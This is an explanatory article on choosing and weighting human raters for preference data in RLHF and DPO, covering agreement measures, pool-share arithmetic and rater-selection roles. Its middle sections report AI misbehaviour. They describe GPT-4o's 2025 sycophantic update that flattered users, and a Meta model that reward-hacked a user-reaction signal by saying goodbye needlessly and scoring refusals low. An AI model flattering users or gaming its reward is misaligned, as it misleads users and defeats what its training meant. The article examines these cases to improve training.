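# Choosing and weighting raters in crowdsourced preference data for AI training

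## What preference labels are and who provides them

A preference label is one rater's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels and use them in post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. In the earlier stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers still depend heavily in post-training on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's comparisons of answers.

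Preference labeling relies on judging being easier than composing. Someone who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can often tell which of two such poems is better. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on post-training, describes preferences as the tool for questions like this, where no answer is simply correct.

### One comparison, from prompt to training

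Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A is short and plain, while answer B is longer and mentions Rayleigh scattering without explaining it. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. Raters first wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to prompts from a collection of about 33,000. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. When the team shuffled them into the data as if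 they were, the model that learned from them overfitted (it memorised its examples) after a single pass, so the team processed each ranking as one unit.

The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Raters take no part in this step, and their preferences affect the finished system only through the scores.

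A reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results. If a is the score of answer A and b the score of answer B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the model predicts that A wins 1/1.37, or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap matters.

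Training applies this rule in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and searching for the scores that make them most probable. If many raters judge the same pair and 73% of them pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 1. During training, a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than a label that confirms them. At a gap of 1, each vote for B lowers the gap in proportion to 0.73 and each vote for A raises it in proportion to 0.27, so the effects cancel out when A has 73% of the votes.

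Each stored record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but doesn't identify the rater. The basic version of the method therefore gives a label the same weight whether it came from a physician, a trained contractor or someone clicking at random, and a group's influence depends on how many labels it supplies. A developer who wants to weight labels differently has to record who gave each one and use that information in training.

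Some developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language model itself can serve as the reward model. The method, DPO, starts from the same triples of prompt, winner and loser. It scores an answer by dividing the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the starting model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. The difference between the winner's and loser's scores goes into the same Bradley–Terry formula, and training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens the result to ordinary supervised learning. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, small by present standards, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning. The choice between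 the two methods changes little for anyone recruiting raters, since both use the same labels and errors in those labels affect training through the same formula.

### Trained pools, open crowds and expert raters

A trained pool is a small group of raters whom the developer or its contractor has screened, instructed and supervised. The best-documented case is OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, which had about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

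An open crowd consists of volunteers, product users, or gig workers whom the developer admits with little or no screening. Examples include visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing different models' answers, and ChatGPT users when OpenAI shows them two answers side by side.

Expert raters have professional or graduate-level knowledge of the prompt's subject. For example, a hospital pharmacist might choose between two answers about a drug interaction.

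Real collections do not always fit these descriptions neatly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how Anthropic gathered labels from paid crowdworkers for a 2022 study. The company chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, banned a few whose work was very poor, and otherwise did not filter by agreement or label quality. It was more selective than a public website but much less selective than OpenAI. Open crowds also contain experts, but the developer usually cannot tell which labels are theirs.

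The labels also differ in form. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on which raters had to favor one response, and simple thumbs-up buttons. Most developers who train on comparisons reduce them to a winner and a loser. This lets them combine labels from different sources in one dataset, but it discards how strongly each rater felt.

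### How far raters agree

Few comparisons come with a correct answer attached, so developers often begin by measuring how far raters agree. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It flatters careless work: two people who toss coins over a choice between two answers will agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The usual measure is kappa:

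kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69. With more than two raters, researchers commonly average kappa over all pairs.

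Kappa is often simpler to calculate for preference labels. If the interface shuffles which answer appears first, and raters don't tend to favour one position, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their trained raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45.

The shortcut fails when raters share a habit. If two raters each pick the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 68%. An observed agreement of 72%, almost the same as OpenAI's, then gives a kappa of only about 0.13, which means the labels are nearly worthless.

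Agreement rates in the low seventies are normal for this work, and much of the disagreement arises because some comparisons are hard to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained models to write summaries, even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. The majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Independent mistakes would produce a similar gain. If each person picks the better answer 83% of the time and errs independently, two people agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person on 78%. This calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard, which they are not, so the close match is partly luck.

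Agreement also differs from reliability, which is how closely a rater's labels follow the quality difference the developer wants to measure. Two raters who both reward length will agree with each other but miss good short answers. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, a second group of raters who had not been screened agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. Their higher agreement could reflect better judgement or a shared shortcut, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

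Whether disagreement among raters is a fault depends on their role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. High agreement is a sensible target when there is a single standard to meet, but not when the raters represent a divided population, because the division is part of what the developer set out to measure.

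### Why developers open the labelling

Cost is one reason to recruit raters beyond a trained pool. Screening, instruction and supervision all cost money, and so do mistakes in setting them up. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. An open crowd provides more labels for the same money, and the extra labels can make up for some loss of quality. The Anthropic researchers in the 2022 study, whom Coyne quotes, hoped that varied data and the “wisdom of the crowd” would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

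Developers also open the labelling to bring in a wider range of people. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly. Critics of RLHF likewise ask whose feedback it uses, since forty contractors cannot speak for hundreds of millions of users. Recruiting more raters does not necessarily solve this problem. Coyne links the scarcity of representative datasets partly to the field's heavy use of crowdworkers, so the cheapest way of adding raters may bring in more people of much the same kind. Before choosing where to recruit, a developer should decide whether having more raters or a wider range of them matters more.

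These gains come with two risks, error and manipulation, and the Bradley–Terry formula can be used to illustrate both. In the earlier pair, 73% of careful raters prefer A, which gives a score gap of 1. If a fifth of the labels come from spammers, raters whose labels carry no information about the answers, and they click at random, A's share falls to about 68% and the fitted gap to 0.78. A still ranks above B, but the signal is weaker. If an organised group supplies the same fifth and always votes for B, A's share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Random error mostly makes the scores less clear, and collecting more labels can compensate for that. A coordinated group shifts the scores in the direction it chooses, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't correct the shift.

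Both problems are hard to detect because comparisons often have no unambiguous right answer, which is also why preference labels are needed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of the method to language models, used labels from Scale AI and found many such comparisons, especially where the two texts were similar. The resulting low agreement complicated quality control. A rater who disagrees with the majority may be careless or hostile, or may have a different but reasonable view.

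### Human labels beside automatic ones in 2026

Human comparison is now one of several sources of training signal. When software can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correct output directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that such rewards are reliable but limited to tasks a machine can verify, while preference reward models apply almost anywhere but need labels.

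AI systems also produce preference labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model picks the better answer in place of a person. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version, the model chooses by applying written principles. Coyne notes that early studies found results similar to or better than those from human feedback, at much lower cost. The people who write the principles still decide what the model should reward, and someone has to judge whether the AI's choices match what those people meant.

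Human labels are therefore most useful for open-ended work, which includes tone, clarity, helpfulness, and questions on which people disagree. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (written scoring criteria, sometimes drafted by experts) as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

Developers continue to pay for such labels. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety and capability report, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces the clause. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers, and Anthropic says its training data may include user feedback. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this work and feedback becomes preference data. The Next Web's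 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of the scale of such work, though a chat may not produce a preference label.

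## How much influence a small trained pool keeps when labelling is opened

Pool share is the fraction of the total training weight that comes from one group of raters. When every label counts equally, as in the basic method, it depends only on the number of labels. If a trained pool supplies n labels and an open crowd supplies m, then

pool share = n / (n + m)

Suppose a developer has 40 trained raters, about as many as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, who give 1,000 labels each. The developer then admits 10,000 volunteers, who give 20 labels each. The volunteers add 200,000 labels to the trained pool's 40,000, so the pool's share of the labels falls from 100% to 16.7%. The calculations below use the same illustrative numbers.

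The formula does not include the number of people. If the same 10,000 volunteers gave only four labels each, they would outnumber the trained raters 250 to 1, but the trained pool would still hold half the weight.

### The weight of one rater

In the example, a trained rater supplies 1,000 of the 240,000 labels (about 0.42%) and a volunteer supplies 20 (about 0.008%). Each trained rater still has 50 times as much influence as a volunteer, although the trained pool as a whole has lost most of its influence.

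The effective number of raters describes how widely the weight is spread. To calculate it, square each rater's share of the weight, add up the squares and divide one by the total. With 40 equal raters the answer is 40. After the opening it is

1 / (40 × (1/240)² + 10,000 × (1/12,000)²) ≈ 1,309

Although 10,040 people took part, the weight is as concentrated as if about 1,300 people had contributed equally. This measure doesn't account for who the raters are, and 1,300 raters with the same background may represent a population worse than 100 carefully chosen ones. There is also no accepted target for this number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how many people it takes to represent a given population among the field's open questions.

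### When the preferred answer changes

Suppose that trained raters and volunteers disagree about one pair of answers: 70% of trained labels favour answer A, but only 40% of crowd labels do. The pooled figure is

0.167 × 70% + 0.833 × 40% = 45%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the trained pool alone would have scored A 0.85 higher than B. With the pooled labels, A scores 0.20 lower than B. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards B, and the 45% of labels that favoured A only weaken the push.

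For this pair, A stays ahead as long as the pool holds more than a third of the weight. If 55% of the crowd had favoured A, the pooled figure would be 57.5%, and A would win at any pool share because both groups would prefer it. A developer can therefore gauge how much the pool's share matters by having both groups label the same few hundred pairs. If the groups rarely prefer different answers, opening the labelling changes the size of the score gaps but seldom changes which answer wins.

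### The price of restoring the pool's share

A developer who wants the pool to keep a larger share can count each trained label more than once. To reach a target share s, the weight on each trained label has to be

weight = s / (1 − s) × m / n

For a half share in the example, that is 1 × 200,000 / 40,000 = 5. The pooled figure for A rises to 55%, so the preference returns to A.

Unequal weights make the result less precise, because random errors in the heavily weighted labels count for more. The loss is measured by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights sum to 400,000 and their squares sum to 40,000 × 25 + 200,000 = 1,200,000, so the 240,000 labels collected have an effective sample size of about 133,000. The statistical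 error of an average is therefore about a third larger than it would be with equal weights.

| Pool share | Weight of a trained label | Weighted share favouring A | Effective sample size | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 1 | 45% | 240,000 | 1,309 |
| 33.3% | 2.5 | 50% | 200,000 | 354 |
| 50% | 5 | 55% | 133,000 | 159 |
| 80% | 20 | 64% | 62,000 | 62 |
| 100% | crowd labels unused | 70% | 40,000 | 40 |

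The effective number of raters, in the last column, falls faster than the effective sample size. When the trained pool has half the total weight, the data keep over half of their statistical precision, but the effective number of raters drops by almost nine-tenths because each trained rater counts 250 times as much as a volunteer. The effective sample size is somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a thousand labels from one person all reflect that person's habits.

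Discarding crowd labels is a simpler way than weighting to give the trained pool half the influence, but a worse one. Keeping only 40,000 of the 200,000 crowd labels would leave 80,000 equally weighted labels in total, well short of the effective sample size of 133,000 under weighting.

A guaranteed share also limits how much further recruitment can improve precision. If the crowd grew to a million labels, the developer would have to raise the weight on each trained label from 5 to 25 to hold the pool at one half, and the effective sample size would rise only to about 154,000. However many volunteers join, it stays below 160,000, four times the number of trained labels. Exceeding that limit requires more trained labels or a smaller guaranteed share.

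### Whether dilution helps

The shift from 70% to 45% can be an improvement or a mistake, depending on what the labels are meant to measure.

Suppose A and B are two replies to someone who asks for advice after a quarrel with a friend, and the trained raters favour A because their instructions reward a formal tone. If 40% of the eventual users would prefer A, the trained pool was 30 points off and the mixture is only 5 points off. Critics of small pools, including Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, have this kind of case in mind. Cai and Li (2025) also point out in *Users as Annotators* that users can judge answers to their own questions better than any hired rater can.

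Now suppose A warns about a dangerous drug interaction and B omits the warning to give a friendlier explanation. The trained raters know the warning matters, but most volunteers do not. Opening the labelling then replaces a good judgement with a worse one, by the same arithmetic.

When volunteers are less accurate than trained raters but not biased in one direction, the effect of adding them depends on how much less accurate they are. Suppose one trained rater and five volunteers judge each pair, the ratio in the example, and the majority decides, with a coin toss for ties. The trained rater alone is right 83% of the time. If all six err independently and each volunteer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 75% of the time. If each volunteer is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Volunteers can therefore be clearly less accurate than trained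 raters and still improve the data, but below some level of accuracy, weighting them equally makes the data worse. One way to avoid this is to estimate each rater's weight from their behaviour, which a later section covers.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. They concluded that the field often assumes, without good grounds, that preferences are stable, universal and objective. If preferences were like that, dilution could only add noise. They also describe how researchers shape the labels by writing the raters' guidelines, even when they label nothing themselves. A developer who opens the labelling but gives every volunteer the same detailed instructions has therefore given up less control than a share of 16.7% suggests.

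### Labels on other prompts

So far both groups have judged the same pairs. In practice a developer might reserve medical questions for trained raters and leave casual conversation to the crowd. This seems to protect the trained pool's judgement where it matters most, but the protection is incomplete if both sets of labels train the same reward model.

A reward model does not keep a separate score sheet for each topic. It has one set of parameters, and every label adjusts them. A greatly simplified model shows the consequence. Let the score of an answer be

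score = a × accuracy + b × warmth

and take two medical answers, one of which is more accurate by one unit while the other is warmer by one unit. The accurate answer leads by a − b. If trained labels alone produce a = 1.10 and b = 0.25, the lead is 0.85 and the model predicts that 70% of raters would prefer the accurate answer. Volunteers who judge only casual conversation, and who like warm replies, might raise b to 1.30. The lead becomes −0.20 and the prediction 45%, although no volunteer has seen a medical question.

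Real reward models have billions of parameters and can partly learn that warmth matters less in medicine. The trained raters' medical labels also counteract the crowd's preference for warmth. How far that preference spreads depends on how many labels each group supplies and how easily the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It will probably spread furthest where the trained pool has supplied few labels.

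*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses this dependence to look for biased labels. An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour on a set of examples would change if one training example counted for less. The researchers prepared one test set on conciseness and another on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They searched a public Anthropic dataset for the labels with the most harmful influence on each, and had four people rejudge a sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. A developer could use the same technique to check whether crowd labels on everyday prompts are changing scores on medical ones.

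### Heavy contributors and the OpenAssistant collection

The example gives every volunteer 20 labels, but open collections are rarely that even. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known volunteer project, OpenAssistant. Its organisers wanted to give outside researchers the kind of data that only a few companies had. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, in which they wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing replies. The dataset contains 161,443 messages, 152,867 of them written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

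That is an average of about 46 tasks per volunteer, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant part of the dataset. They warn that it probably over-represents those users' values and interests. The design encouraged heavy use with points, levels and leaderboards for completed tasks. The software limited each person to eight unfinished tasks at a time, but did not cap the total they could complete.

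Who contributed also depended on who heard about the project. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so the survey describes active members better than the whole crowd. The language counts, which OpenAssistant publishes with the data, do not have this weakness. The data contains 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, but only 4,962 in Chinese and 4,251 in French. Although anyone could contribute, Spanish makes up about a quarter of the messages because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project.

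Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 volunteers in the example supply half of the crowd's labels, or 1,000 each. The pool's share is still 16.7%, but the effective number of raters falls from about 1,300 to about 410. The 40 trained raters and the 100 busiest volunteers together hold 58% of the weight, and the developer may know nothing about those volunteers, though it knows a great deal about the trained raters.

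Paid collections can be even more concentrated. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that taught a model to answer questions by searching the web, five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data. The effective number of raters was at most about 18, which assumes that those five contributed equally and so did the other 51. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, roughly 20 crowdworkers provided about 80% of the data, so the effective number was at most about 31, no matter how many others took part.

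A developer can avoid this problem by paying and recruiting annotators with it in mind. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Since at least half of the annotators completed 26 or more, no one can have supplied more than about 0.5% of the conversations.

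How a project merges votes also affects raters' influence. OpenAssistant required at least three rankings of each set of replies and combined them by Tideman's method, a voting rule that adopts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already adopted. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, the consensus is A, B, C. The reward model learns from the consensus, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. This stops a single eccentric or hostile rater from deciding an item, but it exaggerates majorities. If 55% of raters prefer B, a panel of three chooses B about 57% of the time, and larger panels choose it more often. In the running example, merging would further reduce the influence of the pool's minority view.

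The OpenAssistant data did not show clearly how well volunteers' rankings work for training. Kilcher and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models on some tests but not others, while OpenAI had reported consistent gains for InstructGPT. One possible reason is that the volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's raters ranked replies from the model being trained.

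### Mixing reward signals

Developers often keep the sources of feedback apart, train a reward model on each and combine the scores when they train the language model:

total reward = w₁ × main reward + w₂ × user reward

The number of labels no longer determines each group's influence. A signal built from 40,000 expert labels can have a larger weight than one built from 100 million clicks. Influence also depends on how widely each signal's scores spread, so the weights alone don't give each group's share. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and the user reward 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so the user reward decides the outcome despite its smaller weight.

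OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had “focused too much on short-term feedback”.

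OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explained that OpenAI trains its models on reward signals from many sources, and that which signals it chooses and how it weights them shape the models' behaviour. The April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

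This is dilution at the level of rewards, because adding a signal that opposed OpenAI's main one was enough to reduce the main signal's influence, even without lowering its weight. But it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since OpenAI gave no weights, called its assessment early and named several changes that may have played a part.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Training had used much the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong.

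### Meta's experiment with the weight of a user signal

OpenAI's case is a single update with several changes. Meta's work on reinforcement learning from user feedback, by Han and colleagues, is more informative about weights because the researchers changed only one weight. They used Love reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions from a million examples, selected so that 10% had a heart. That selection is itself a form of weighting, because it makes each reply with a heart count about 111 times as much as it would in ordinary traffic, relative to a reply without one.

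The team trained two further reward models, for helpfulness and safety, on annotators' comparisons. It then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while the Love signal had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each signal had its own prompts, so the team was mixing training tasks rather than adding three scores for the same answer.

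| Weight of Love signal | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing “bye” |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" appears in the table because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing it were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the highest Love weight learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, such as in reply to gibberish. It had carried a pattern from one kind of conversation into another, much as crowd labels on casual prompts can affect medical answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

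The Love model also gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Filtering the training data helped only a little, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Safety scores still fell in both versions that used the Love signal.

Han and colleagues considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker at that weight than at the larger one. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and the 9.7% gain was an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,097. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.034 but assumed that prompts were independent. People who use hearts often will appear many times in such a test, and allowing for this could make the result inconclusive. The 28% gain at the larger weight is large enough to be more secure. The losses in helpfulness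 were scored by a reward model, not by people, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

### Fixed shares, caps and separate reward models

A fixed share suits a developer who trusts the trained pool on a definable set of questions. It works better by topic than across the whole dataset. If the 40 raters in the example spend all their time on a quarter of the prompts, and the crowd spreads its labels evenly, the pool supplies 44% of the labels on those prompts, even without extra weighting. On a contested pair where 70% of the pool and 40% of the crowd prefer A, as before, the pooled figure would be 53% and A would win. To keep the share fixed, the developer must recalculate the weights whenever the crowd grows. A weight of 5 that gives the pool half of the total at 200,000 crowd labels gives it only 16.7% at a million.

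A cap limits how many labels from one person enter training. It reduces the influence of heavy contributors, which a fixed share for the pool does not do, but it can raise or lower the pool's share depending on whether it also applies to the trained raters. In the version of the example with 100 very active volunteers, limiting every volunteer to 100 labels removes 90,000 labels and raises the pool's share from 16.7% to 26.7%. If the same limit applies to the trained raters, their share falls to 3.5%. Giving every person equal total weight would reduce it to 0.4%. Equal weighting may be right for questions of taste, but it removes nearly all the influence of a pool that the developer has paid to train.

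Getting equal contributions from annotators can also be expensive. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of how people judge fairness in AI systems, collected new labels because an older dataset had not required the same number from each annotator. The study then had to add back some of the older data to get classifiers that performed well, and so lost information about annotators' education, LGBTQ+ identity and personal opinions, which the older dataset lacked. It still controlled each annotator's influence on the most controversial pairs, where that influence matters most, and a developer with a limited budget could do the same. A cap also assumes that each account is one person, a problem covered in the later section on manipulation.

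With separate reward models, developers can change the balance without collecting labels again, and can see which signal favoured an answer. However, they must also choose weights for the models, and no formula for this is as simple as the one for label shares. Meta trained several versions with different weights and compared them. That is feasible for a large company, though each version occupied 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days.

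Another drawback of weighted sums is that a large enough gain on one signal can offset a loss on another. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only for answers that are already helpful enough. A developer could similarly use the trained pool's reward model to exclude answers below a minimum standard of accuracy and safety, and the open crowd's reward model to choose among the rest. The crowd could then strongly influence tone and style, but its preferences could not make up for a missing drug warning. Meta left conditional scoring for future work, so its advantage over well-chosen weights remains unproven.

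## Selecting raters for skill and for representation

A developer has to decide what the labels are for before choosing raters, because the purpose determines who is qualified. Coyne calls the three roles described earlier "extension", "evidence" and "authority".

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, so the best rater is the one who most reliably answers as the designers would. The designers can overrule a label they think is wrong, because their own view is the standard.

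When ratings serve as evidence, raters tell the designers something the designers did not know. Raters need knowledge of the subject to judge a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe. To learn what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive, a developer can either draw a sample that resembles the community or recruit people who know it well. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024), a study on adapting language models to online communities, took the second approach. The researchers had tried posting survey questions in Reddit forums, but moderators deleted the posts and some forums banned the accounts. Four people who followed political news closely and three active members of diet forums answered for the communities, after a preliminary test on some of the questions.

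When raters act as an authority, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. He thinks a single rater cannot have this standing, but a group can if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has accepted its decisions as binding.

A developer should also word the question to suit the rater's role. For extension, one of Coyne's examples is "Which best fits company policy?" A developer who wants evidence can ask whether an answer is true, given what the rater knows, and one who wants raters to exercise authority can ask whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all. If the instructions just ask for the "helpful, truthful and harmless" answer, raters have to guess which role the developer wants them to take. Coyne suspects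 this explains some of the low agreement in published studies.

### A medical answer and a political answer

Suppose a model tells a user how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The correct figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and AI developers usually know no more about it than other people do. Coyne treats questions like this as a matter of evidence about facts. Pharmacists are qualified to judge the answer, unlike a cross-section of the public or someone who is good at guessing what the developer's engineers would prefer.

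Pharmacists have no special authority on the tone of the same answer. Coyne thinks developers may settle questions of style themselves, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. One medical answer can therefore need two groups of raters, so he recommends collecting data on each quality separately. He thinks the same three roles should help decide how to combine the results when they conflict.

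Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact, but he still assigns the question to authority, because a refusal by a widely used system raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A developer could reasonably object if a representative sample voted for the model to stay silent about something well established. The example is easier to accept if raters decide only whether the model discusses the election, not who won it. A question with no factual answer, such as how much space to give each side in an essay on abortion, fits the authority role better.

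Coyne also argues that the roles of evidence and authority can be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, counts both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. Authority can't be combined with extension, because a developer who recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff is left with its own judgement instead of the public's. If it still presents the labels as the public's choice, it also appears to share responsibility for harmful answers that reflect its own decisions.

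### Tools for finding skilled raters

Checking credentials is the quickest way to screen raters for skill. For *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), researchers recruited people who followed US politics to judge sentences, and trained them on 40 that experts had already labelled. Five of the ten professors and four of the six journalists qualified as top-quality participants, compared with 86 of the 370 students (23%). A credential seems to have improved the odds, though it is hard to say by how much with so few professors and journalists. Students still made up 85% of the top-quality group because there were so many of them, so a project that admitted only professors and journalists would have kept nine top-quality participants and excluded the other 92.

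A rater's platform history is also easy to check. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gives Master status to workers with a strong record, and Anthropic invited only Masters based in the United States for its 2022 study. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the team also tried the site's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. A good record shows that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but that work may have been very different from comparing two answers.

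A qualification task tests raters on the work itself and can also teach them how to do it. *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowdworkers argue with each other about the right answer, began with little training, and many workers didn't understand the rules. Filtering workers by their score on gold questions, which have an agreed answer, didn't help because it taught them nothing. *Cicero* then added a quiz that introduced each concept, asked a question about it and gave feedback on the answer. Workers who used up their retries without reaching the pass mark could not continue.

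Smaller projects can add personal feedback. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise unstated, candidates completed a screening task and then training. They labelled a practice batch on their own, and an expert reviewed it with them to find systematic errors. This feedback is practical with five annotators but not with thousands of volunteers.

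Many developers also compare applicants' labels with their own. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement among raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screens. It also describes how developers gradually expand a group of "super-raters" who agree closely with experts.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of model answers, applied a similar standard to raters already at work. Its 70 full-time crowdworkers at first disagreed with the researchers about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria. After two months of almost daily discussion, agreement had risen from 60–70% to 88–92%. This is a success for a project that wants to extend its designers' judgement, but on gun control the higher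 figure shows only that the workers had learned the researchers' position.

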